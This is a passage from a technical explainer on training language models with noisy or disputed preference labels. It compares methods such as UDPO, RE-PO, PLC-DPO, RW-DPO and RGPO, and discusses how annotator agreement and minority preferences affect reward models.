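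Some of the advantage over DPO may have little to do with noise rates. IPO, which trains every margin towards a fixed target and does not estimate the noise, beat DPO by 14 points on the original summaries. Any loss that keeps margins from growing without limit may provide much of the same benefit.

The methods differ more clearly in the reward-model results. Wang and colleagues generated 20 responses to each prompt, used the reward model to pick one, and compared that response with the starting model's normal output. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate was 75.5% with the standard loss, 75.7% with either smoothing or the debiased loss, and 79.4% with URM.

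UDPO still needs the noise rate ε, or at least an upper limit on it, because a depends on ε. Wang and colleagues tune a and argue that setting it too high is harmless. They prove that the loss still leads to the correct solution when the real rate is below the assumed one, and they extend the proof to rates that vary between pairs, provided a is large enough for the pair with the highest rate.

The proof, however, assumes that every true preference is certain, so any disagreement must be an error. Pushing the policy to 100% is right under that assumption, but for the 75/25 pair above, an assumed error rate of 30% would turn a real division of opinion into unanimity, as it would with rDPO. No value of a that the method allows can correct for the padded replies, where most labels are wrong.

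In tests on dialogue data, a version of UDPO with rescaled gradients did best with a large a. Win rate against the starting model is a poor check for overconfidence, because a policy can win more comparisons while becoming far too certain about questions on which people disagree. A developer who wants to preserve this disagreement should choose a smaller a than the one with the highest win rate.

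## Weighting each pair by its estimated reliability

A loss with a single noise rate applies the same correction to the label on the 10 AM appointment as to the label on two nearly equal replies. But during training, the policy makes its own prediction for each pair. Combining that prediction with the noise rate gives an estimate of the chance that the pair's label is flipped.

### The chance that one label is a flip

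Write p for the probability that the policy gives to the label, which is σ(h), and ε for the noise rate. In the flipping formula, (1 − ε)p is the part that comes from correct labels and ε(1 − p) the part that comes from flips. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flip is the second part divided by the sum of both:

chance of a flip = ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Suppose the noise rate is 0.2 and the model gives a 90% probability that the rejected reply is the preferred one, so that p is 0.1. The chance that the label was flipped is then 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%. In the other 31% of such cases, the labeller really did prefer the less popular reply, so acting on the estimate will sometimes overrule a sincere minority choice.

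The estimated chance that a label was flipped depends heavily on the noise rate, ε. For the same model prediction, it is 32% if ε is 5% and 86% if ε is 40%. The estimate also depends on the model being right about how people's preferences divide.

A developer can respond to the 69% chance that the label is wrong in three ways. Down-weighting multiplies the pair's usual influence by 0.31. Splitting trains on both directions, with a weight of 0.31 on the given label and 0.69 on its reverse. Reversing puts all the weight on the opposite label. The last column of this illustrative table shows the resulting push on the policy, on the scale of DPO's gradient weight.

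| Response | Weight on the label | Weight on its reverse | Push towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Down-weight | 0.31 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Split | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Reverse | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |

Splitting still pushes the policy towards a label that is probably wrong, because the label's estimated 31% chance of being right is higher than the 10% that the policy gives it now. Splitting pushes towards the given label whenever the noise rate is below one half. The push from reversing is small because the policy already favours the other reply.

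### RE-PO: learning the noise rate during training

Developers rarely know the noise rate, so *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it along with the policy. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when some quantities are hidden, and treats whether each label is correct as the hidden quantity.

1. Assume a starting reliability for each annotator, meaning the share of that person's labels that are correct. Cao and colleagues start at 0.9.
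2. For each pair in a batch, compute the chance that its label is correct, using Bayes' rule with a noise rate of one minus the annotator's reliability.
3. Update the policy, splitting each pair's weight between the label and its reverse according to that chance.
4. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average chance for their labels in the batch, then take the next batch.

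For example, an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 might have three labels in a batch, with chances of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.31 of being correct. Those chances average 0.75, so the annotator's reliability falls to 0.88.

Many datasets do not record who labelled what. For these, Cao and colleagues treat all labels as the work of one annotator, so RE-PO learns a single noise rate. Applied to DPO, each step then has the same gradient as the UDPO loss, with ε learned instead of tuned. While the reliability is above one half, a noisy label still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, only more weakly, as in the table, and other pairs have to move the policy in the right direction. This differs from the description by Cao and colleagues, who write that a noisy label turns the optimisation towards the true preference.

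RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B, while rDPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%. RE-PO also improved three other preference losses in most comparisons, although simple label smoothing beat it in two of eight on this measure. The seven-point gain for Mistral-7B depends on the initial reliability estimate and how fast it is updated. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 lowered the win rate to about 31%, and updating faster or slower lowered it to between 30% and 33%. Cao and colleagues used the best-scoring settings for their main results, so a developer who cannot tune them on the same benchmark should probably expect a smaller gain.

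Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to an annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are exactly right. When they tested the method with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct, the estimates closely followed the amount of noise they had added. An overconfident model would distort the estimate, though. Suppose people truly split 75/25 on every pair and nobody makes a mistake, but the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 95%. The estimated reliability then settles at 78%, because 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.05 is about 0.75, and this wrongly implies that 22% of the labels are flipped.

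### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues give each pair its own noise rate ε, instead of using a single rate for all pairs, and minimise −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. A logistic regression, the flip model, predicts ε from six numbers: the average and the difference of the two replies' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit scores. Training begins with a warm-up, in which the partly trained policy helps to fit the flip model, and then alternates between updating the flip model on some batches and the policy on others. If a pair's predicted flip rate exceeds one half, training on it moves the policy away from the pair's label.

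The six features don't depend on which reply won, so the method assigns a label the same flip rate whether it favours the longer reply or the shorter one. It therefore cannot represent labellers whose errors all favour the longer reply.

In the main tests, Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of labels according to a randomly initialised logistic model of such features. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with their method won 68.5% of comparisons with its starting model, against 56.1% when trained with DPO, and ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, against 65.0%. The test suits the method, because the simulated flips follow the same kind of formula the method fits. They made the test harder by giving the fitted model only length, but they flipped only labels whose simulated flip chance exceeded 0.8, so the features almost determined which labels were wrong.

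With no added flips, the new loss had almost no advantage over DPO. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B won 66.9% of comparisons with the new loss and 67.0% with DPO. On a second dataset, it won 88.7% with the new loss and 87.0% with DPO. Human errors in these datasets may not follow the six features closely enough for the method to find them, or may be too rare to matter.

### PLC-DPO: keep, reverse or neutralise

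Neither approach has a separate treatment for pairs whose replies are equally good. *PLC-DPO* adds one. Dividing the gap between a pair's margin and the running average by a running measure of spread gives a standardised margin z. In the main settings, three scores follow:

keep = A + z / 0.55

reverse = B − z / 0.55

tie = C − |z| / 1.15

A, B and C are constants that set a starting preference for each treatment. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to one. If the constants are equal, a pair one unit of spread below the average gets 2% for keep, 91% for reverse and 6% for tie. At z = 0 the three weights are equal, and the method uses ordinary DPO because the evidence favours no treatment. Otherwise it blends the three losses with DPO according to how dominant the largest weight is. For the pair in the example, about 70% of the total weight goes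 to the reversed label.

Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can largely reverse a label even when that label matches the policy's ranking. For example, if the average margin is 1 and the spread is 0.8, this happens to a pair with a margin of 0.2, whose z is −1.

There is modest evidence that the tie weight identifies uninformative pairs. On MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, the weight averaged 0.081 when they were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when a tie was the most common verdict. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small. Removing the tie treatment lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, a much smaller drop than removing reversal caused.

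### RW-DPO: doubt only what the policy contradicts

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight w and model the chance of its label as

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

This is the earlier likelihood with a separate flip rate of 1 − w for every pair. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. Because each pair has its own weight, the method could treat every label that the policy contradicts as an error. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that is zero at w = 1, grows as w falls, and levels off so that it stays finite for a full reversal.

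For a language model, the algorithm (RW-DPO) runs as follows.

1. Train with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of updates.
2. Divide each new margin by the typical spread of the 2,000 most recent ones, without subtracting an average.
3. Keep w at 1 if the scaled margin is above −0.85, which means that the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.
4. Otherwise lower w by a formula that reduces it further as the contradiction grows, and update the policy with the new weights.

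If the scaled margin gives the label a probability of 10%, w is about 0.62. If the unscaled margin is the same, this weight cuts the pair's push from 0.90 to about 0.05. With these settings w cannot fall below 0.54, so the method nearly ignores the labels estimated to be least reliable but never reverses one.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flips from one label per pair. If a correct label and a flip are equally likely beforehand, and the true preference is known to be 75/25, even the best possible test will misclassify a quarter of labels. To identify every flip among 20,000 labels, a method would need true preferences of roughly 99.995% on all pairs. Pairs with a clear mistake, like the 10 AM appointment, may come close to that, but the pair on practical help and empathy does not.

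Simulations with known true preferences support this. When Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a true preference of at least 97%, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO flagged nearly all the flips, but also 15% of the correct labels. With random flips, weighting each pair separately improved little on using one tuned noise rate for all pairs. The relative error in the estimated preferences was 0.632 for DPO, 0.385 for a likelihood with one tuned noise rate, and 0.381 for RW-DPO.

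Luo and colleagues tuned every method in these simulations on a fifth of the data with correct labels. The tuning mattered, since RW-DPO's average error under random flips was 0.502 with a fixed cut of 0.85, the value they later used for the language model.

### A comparison on flipped UltraFeedback labels

For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes through the data. They repeated each run three times. They used a Skywork reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means a model did as well as DPO on clean labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

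| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Across the three settings with flipped labels, the average win rate was 54.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods maintained their win rates as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, while DPO's fell by more than 11 points.

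RW-DPO achieved this while flagging only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Of the labels it flagged, 24% were flips at the lowest flip rate, 40% at the middle one and 50% at the highest. Random flagging would have given 10%, 20% and 30%, so the flags were better than chance, though at least half were wrong at every flip rate.

### Why flipped labels can beat clean ones

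If two methods differ only in how well they handle flipped labels, a policy trained with 30% of the labels flipped should not outperform one trained on the original labels. For RW-DPO, deleting every flagged pair would have lowered the share of flipped labels only from 30% to about 26%. If the trend in the table holds, DPO would win about 38% of comparisons with 26% of the labels flipped, far below RW-DPO's 55.1%.

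PLC-DPO's results make label repair an even less likely explanation. When Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the final policies, the share of the correction that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, as it would if the corrections were random. In *PLC-DPO*'s own test with 20% flips, however, flipped pairs received clearly more reversal weight over the whole run, so the formula may detect flips better during training than at the end. Even so, PLC-DPO's measured corrections were no stronger on flipped pairs than on others, and it did as well as a method whose corrections were two to three times stronger on flipped pairs.

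Part of the explanation may be that the judge disagrees with some of the "clean" labels. According to *PLC-DPO*, a Skywork reward model disagrees with 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels in a held-out sample. PLC-DPO gave a disputed pair a higher reversal weight than an undisputed one 78% of the time. The paper presents this as agreement with an independent model, but a reward model from the same series judges its benchmarks and those of Luo and colleagues. A method that discounts the disputed labels therefore moves the policy towards responses that the judge scores highly.

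Training speed may also explain why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did better than DPO. After one pass through unflipped data, DPO won 37.8% of comparisons with the two-pass reference, while PLC-DPO won 48.5% and RW-DPO 48.8%. The reference had gained 12 points from its second pass and might have gained more from a third. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes a policy's margins grow. A method that changes the policy faster could therefore win more of these comparisons without identifying any wrong labels.

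The methods whose answers the judge preferred most often were the least accurate at ranking the dataset's clean test pairs. With 30% of training labels flipped, accuracy was 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO, which had the lowest win rate.

This benchmark therefore measures a whole training recipe that includes label repair. A more direct test would keep RW-DPO's weights but shuffle them among the pairs. If the win rate stayed about the same, the benefit would have to come from something other than identifying unreliable labels. Training the clean-label reference for longer would show how much of the gap is due to speed.

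### When a policy grades its own labels

The most serious objection to these methods is circularity: the policy learned from the labels that it now evaluates. The argument has four steps.

1. The policy's predictions come largely from the labels under suspicion.
2. If many of those labels share an error, the policy learns the error.
3. Correct labels then contradict the policy, so Bayes' rule marks them as likely flips.
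4. Reweighting strengthens the error, which makes the correct labels look even more suspicious.

Random flips cause little trouble at the second step, because they do not favour one kind of reply and the policy can still learn the majority's preference. The trouble comes with errors like those in the padded-reply example, where 80% of labels on the affected pairs favour padding and 10% of all labels are wrong. A policy that has learned the 80% preference gives a correct label for the short reply a 31% chance of being a flip, but gives a wrong label for the padded reply only a 3% chance.

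Training with a noise rate fixed at 10% then raises the policy's preference for padding from 80% to 87.5%, as it did with rDPO, and the estimated probability that a correct label is wrong rises from 31% to 44%. The process stops there in this illustration, so the feedback does not always keep growing. If the developer had set the rate at 20%, it would continue until the policy's preference for padding reached 100%.

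RW-DPO has the same problem in an exact form. Reversing every label and replacing each w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data are equally consistent with most labels being right and most being wrong. The penalty and an initial round of DPO select the first interpretation. Luo and colleagues therefore need the initial policy to point in the right direction for their guarantees to hold, and they note that even a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips depend on the content. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO can fail similarly if the starting model is badly misaligned.

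### Whether warm-up and caution break the loop

One remedy is to delay the corrections until the policy has learned some general patterns. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 20% of labels flipped, adding this warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6% and the win rate from 57.4% to 70.0%. Removing both the warm-up and the rule that holds back uncertain corrections lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%.

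With 20% of labels flipped, lengthening PLC-DPO's warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised its average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, but the method became no better at ranking flipped pairs above the others. A longer warm-up also gives the policy more time to learn any systematic bias in the labels.

*PLC-DPO* includes a harder test, in which the flipped labels are concentrated on difficult pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the average reversal weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the untouched ones, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair only 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 49% with 20% of labels flipped and 59% with 30%. The method could favor wrong labels if the policy already ranked the difficult pairs incorrectly, because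 flipping their labels would make them match the policy's errors.

The other approach is to nearly ignore doubtful pairs instead of reversing their labels. This caution is justified for random flips because it avoids adding new errors. If RW-DPO had reversed every label it flagged in the language-model experiment, the error rate would have risen from 10% to about 17% in the first setting and from 20% to 23% in the second, and stayed at 30% in the third. But in a simulation with very clear mistakes, a more aggressive setting reversed 85% of the flipped labels, and 99% of its reversals were correct.

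Splitting labels is cautious, but it helps less against a shared bias. In the padded example, with the policy at 80% and the noise rate at 10%, splitting leaves a correct label with 62% of its usual influence and a wrong label with 86%. The correct labels were already a minority, and their share of the total influence shrinks further even though the method reverses none of them.

### Evidence from outside the loop

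Trusted labels address the first step of the objection. CleanRM, a method by Pan, Yang and colleagues, combines these labels with separate error rates for good and bad replies.

Separate error rates for good and bad replies matter because they affect how likely a given label is to be wrong. Suppose we estimate from a trusted sample that labellers mark 20% of bad replies as good but only 10% of good replies as bad. If a model gives a 90% probability that a reply is bad, but the reply is labelled good, the chance that the label is wrong is 0.18 / 0.27, or 67%. If instead the model gives a 90% probability that the reply is good, but it is labelled bad, the chance is 0.09 / 0.17, or 53%.

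A developer can also use trusted labels to set the weights without modeling how errors arise. In meta-reweighting, the developer takes a trial training step, measures how it changes an outer objective, such as the loss on trusted pairs, and adjusts the weights to improve that objective. For a small step, a pair gains weight if its gradient points in the same general direction as the outer objective's gradient, and loses weight if it points the other way. A pair whose label wrongly favors a padded reply would lose weight if enough of the trusted pairs favored a shorter reply.

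Qu, Li and Yuan's metadata-free version needs no trusted labels, which makes it cheaper but also makes it depend on the policy again. At 40% noise, it barely separated correct pairs from flipped ones.

SelectiveRM, also by Pan, Yang and colleagues, builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another with the lowest total penalty. Optimal transport can assign a high penalty to a label that conflicts with the labels on similar responses, and a partial matching can leave out the labels with the highest penalties. But comparing a label with those on similar responses doesn't reveal an error that they all share.

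A developer needs more trusted labels when the shared error affects fewer pairs. In a random sample of 200 from the 10,000 pairs, about 20 would have a padded reply. An expert would dispute about 16 of those 20 labels but only about four of the other 180, so anyone who sorted the results by type of reply would notice the bias. If the same bias affected only 1% of pairs, the sample would contain about two of them, too few to distinguish the bias from random mistakes.

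## Agreement among several annotators, and minority preferences

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may prefer to ask several ordinary annotators about the same pair and take the majority's choice. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 84% of the time. All three are right 42% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). The majority of five would be right 90% of the time.

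But the second and third labels could have gone to two new pairs instead. Information, measured in bits, allows a comparison. If either reply is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is always right carries one bit, and a label that is right with probability a carries

1 + a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

which is 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy. This illustration compares four ways to spend three such labels.

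| Use of three labels | Accuracy of the resulting labels | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| One label on each of three pairs | 75% | 0.57 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping the vote count | 84% | 0.45 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping only the majority's choice | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, dropping it unless they agree | 96% | 0.34 bits |

Three labels on different pairs carry about 50% more information than the majority vote of three labels on one pair. Keeping the vote count recovers some of the loss, because a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 75%, no better than a single label. Repeated labels are a better choice if suitable prompts are scarce, or if the model is large enough to memorise each wrong label.

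The gain from voting also shrinks if annotators share errors. Suppose all annotators mislabel the same 15% of pairs and err independently on the rest, so each is still 75% accurate. A majority of three is then right 82% of the time, and more annotators cannot raise that above 85%. Language models are cheap extra annotators, but they may agree because they share errors. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models agreed on 80–90% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

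Relabelling a dataset can change many labels without changing the trained model much. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and switched the label between harmful and safe on 27.5% of them. The new labels raised a classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811.

### Meta's test of agreement

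Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested whether annotator agreement matters when training reward models for Meta's social chatbots. Three annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The researchers built three training sets from these labels: one with only the unanimous pairs, one with all labels including conflicting ones, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair. They trained pointwise reward models, which score each reply separately, and pairwise ones, which read both replies together.

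| Training labels | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pointwise, single-label test pairs | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, single-label test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 66.8% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 60.6% |
| All labels | 70.6% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% | 72.5% | 60.7% |

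The baseline was presumably an existing reward model that had not seen these labels, since random guessing would score 50%. On unanimous test pairs, the training sets gave accuracies too close to rank. A developer could therefore have bought one label per pair for a third of the price and lost little or no accuracy.

The choice of test set mattered much more. Training raised pointwise accuracy by about four points on unanimous pairs, but by at most 1.2 points on pairs with a single label. A rough calculation suggests why. If half of the pairs were unanimous and the baseline scored at chance on the others, its accuracy on the whole set would be about 58%, close to the 59% observed. A gain of four points on the unanimous half would then raise overall accuracy by only two points, and a developer would need four times as many test pairs to detect it as reliably.

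Training and evaluation may therefore need different data. Wrong labels on similar pairs can cancel out in training, but in evaluation they lower the measured accuracy however many pairs there are. If 75% of the test labels are right, even a perfect model scores only 75%. With more pairs, developers could eventually tell which of two models is better, but not how close either is to the best possible score. Test sets are also relatively small and developers reuse them, so labelling each pair three times is easier to afford.

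Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among annotators. They kept only high-agreement labels when teaching the chatbots to decide when to generate an image. Their main test also measured only accuracy, so it would not detect any narrowing of the score gaps between replies.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

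A majority vote counts every annotator equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that each item has one true label, and it alternates between estimating those labels and estimating the error rates.

1. Start with a provisional label for each pair, such as the majority's choice.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each possible label when the true label is A, B or a tie.
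3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Unlike RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's method compares annotators with one another. It therefore needs several labels per pair but no language model.

When there are only two possible labels, both equally likely beforehand, an annotator of accuracy a adds log(a / (1 − a)) to the log-odds of the reply they choose. Suppose an annotator who is 90% accurate prefers reply A, and two who are 60% accurate prefer reply B. The first annotator adds log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to the log-odds of A. The other two each add log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 to the log-odds of B, or 0.81 together. The difference of 1.39 gives A an 80% chance of being the true preference, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

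*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to preference training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates the true label for each pair, drops estimated ties, and trains on the rest. It also weights each pair's loss according to the level of agreement among reliable annotators. With the default setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

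RGPO estimates the label from the log-odds of the annotators' reliability scores, but it computes the agreement weight from the scores themselves. In the example, the accurate annotator contributes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43%, of the total reliability. The weight is therefore about 0.51, nearly the same as for an even split, even though the estimated label has an 80% probability of being correct.

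With preference data from MultiPref, which 227 people labelled, RGPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.8% to 52.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, Llama's score rose by 2.9 points and Qwen's fell by 1.1. Gains were often larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

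It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO also removes many contested pairs, since it estimates that 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 are ties, compared with 12% in each under simple voting. Agreement weights alone gave Llama a win rate of only 35.8%, while the estimated labels alone gave 37.5%. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on annotators' own stated confidence, which reached 36.1%, but that filter removed only 4% of the annotations. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

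The reliability scores can also be poor estimates. Some MultiPref annotators scored below 0.4 mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person, although a position's score may combine labels from many people. They found systematic differences between positions and still obtained gains on most measures, but these scores cannot identify unreliable individuals.

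### A minority view that looks like error

Dawid and Skene's assumption of one true label causes trouble when annotators differ over values. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer practical help to empathy and 30% prefer empathy. Everyone follows their own view 90% of the time, and everyone is 90% accurate on questions with a clear answer, such as the 10 AM appointment. If a fifth of the pairs turn on the choice between help and empathy, the method will take the majority's view as the truth on those pairs. The estimated accuracy of a minority annotator is then

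0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

A vote from that person has a weight of 1.05 in log-odds, compared with 2.20 for someone in the majority. The lower weight also applies to the 10 AM appointment, where both annotators are equally reliable. If half of the pairs involved the value question, the minority's estimated accuracy would be 50% and their votes would have zero weight on every pair.

RGPO's more detailed error rates do not solve this problem, because they can represent an annotator who avoids choosing or who favours whichever reply comes first, but not one who favours the more empathetic reply in either position. Estimating reliability separately for each topic would restore the minority's influence on factual pairs. On the value question, however, the minority's estimated accuracy would be 10%, which gives each of their votes a weight of −2.20, so a vote for the empathetic reply would count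 as evidence for the practical one.

Patterns of dissent can help separate a shared view from carelessness. Two minority annotators in this example would both oppose the majority's view on 81% of the value pairs. Two careless annotators with the same 74% overall accuracy, but random errors, would both oppose it on only 7% of those pairs. When dissenters agree this often, they share either a preference or a bias, and someone has to read the pairs to find out which.

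### Removing inconsistent annotators

Another approach is to compare annotators with their own earlier answers instead of with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each person 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. Someone with an unusual but settled view should answer most repeats the same way, while someone answering at random will not. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 items at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

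Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency when they found that removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. Their data came from PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. They grouped the prompts by type of harm and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a group, compared with random sets of that person's ratings.

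The paper's appendix supports a smaller figure, in which removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed 11.3% of verdicts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 prompts or 18.7%.

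The 13-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

Even one verdict in nine is probably an overestimate for ordinary data. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 64% of the prompts in *PluriHarms* from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift in ratings can change the verdict. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably have changed some verdicts too.

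The measure probably also flags some good annotators. PluriHarms contains prompts at every level of harm, so someone who sensibly rates mild requests about weapons low and severe ones high will have widely spread ratings within that group, and may count as less consistent than someone who rates every request about weapons as dangerous. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so filtering them out would make the labels stricter and might remove a sincere view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

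### Consensus or a record of disagreement

The case for consensus is strongest where a label can be wrong. For example, a label that marks 2 PM as a good answer to a request for 10 AM doesn't need to be preserved as a minority view. Even on questions of taste, an assistant that gives everyone the same reply pleases the most people by giving the majority's favourite. Huang and colleagues add that the true preference in their model is meant only to summarise conflicting labels, not to impose one objectively correct answer.

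However, the method can give a badly overconfident summary. If ten annotators, each rated 90% accurate, split seven to three, it gives odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of the majority's choice. Those odds would be justified if all ten were estimating the same fact, but they are not useful for describing a population in which three people in ten want something else.

Simpler agreement rules have a similar effect. If a population splits 70/30 on a question of value, a random panel of three favours the majority's choice 78% of the time. Among unanimous panels, the figure is 93%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is 0.85 for single labels and 2.54, exactly three times as large, for unanimous ones. If the split came from labelling errors, this amplification would help by bringing the labels closer to the truth.

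One reason to keep disagreement in the data is that it shows where people's preferences differ. A consensus rule overrules the same people every time the same question of value comes up, whereas random errors affect different annotators on different pairs. Dropping contested pairs leaves the model with no examples from the questions on which users differ most. It also hides the disagreement from developers who might otherwise let users set their own preference.

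Li and colleagues find that some of the disagreement in PluriHarms follows a pattern. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and those with more education gave lower ones. Models adapted to individual annotators also predicted those annotators' ratings better than models of the average person did. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. The low figures are still consistent with annotators having made up some answers on the spot.

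Consensus is therefore a reasonable rule for pairs where the developer can say what would make a label wrong. For other pairs, the vote count is worth keeping even if the developer later follows the majority.

### Soft labels and separate models

A soft label records the share s of annotators who preferred reply A. Training then minimises

s × L(h) + (1 − s) × L(−h)

where L is the ordinary loss and h the margin in favour of A. With s at 0.7, the model settles on a 70% preference for A. The formula resembles label smoothing, but the amount of smoothing now comes from the votes on each pair instead of one assumed noise rate. Seven separate labels for A and three for B give the same average loss, so Meta's training set with every label already amounted to soft labelling. In that experiment, it scored less than one point below unanimous pairs, so keeping the disagreement had little cost in accuracy.

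Soft labels preserve disagreement in the scores but not necessarily in the model's replies. In the formula for the best policy, the score gap is divided by the penalty constant β. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, a 70/30 preference makes the trained policy about 4,800 times as likely to write the majority's preferred reply as the minority's. The minority would almost never see the reply it prefers, even though the reward model represents its views accurately.

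Separate reward models for each group allow other choices. Suppose the 70% group and the 30% group would score three replies as follows.

| Reply | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average, weighted 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Both combined | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The practical reply has the highest average score, but the combined reply scores almost as well on average and much better with the minority. A developer could choose the combined reply by maximising the score of the less satisfied group, or could give each user the reply that suits their group. A single model trained on everyone's labels would tend to favour the practical reply, without showing how much the minority loses.

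This approach needs enough labels from each group and some way to define the groups. The weak effect of traits in PluriHarms suggests that demographic categories would define them poorly. Grouping people by how they vote requires annotator identities, which datasets such as HelpSteer2 do not provide. Comparing scores between groups also assumes that a one-point difference means the same in each group. Under the Bradley-Terry model, less consistent choices produce smaller score gaps, so a group that labels carelessly can appear to have weaker preferences.

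## Three ways preference data becomes out of date

A vote count describes how one group of people chose between two particular replies, at one time and under one set of instructions. If a developer collected votes on the replies to the panicking speaker a year ago, three kinds of change could have made those votes out of date.

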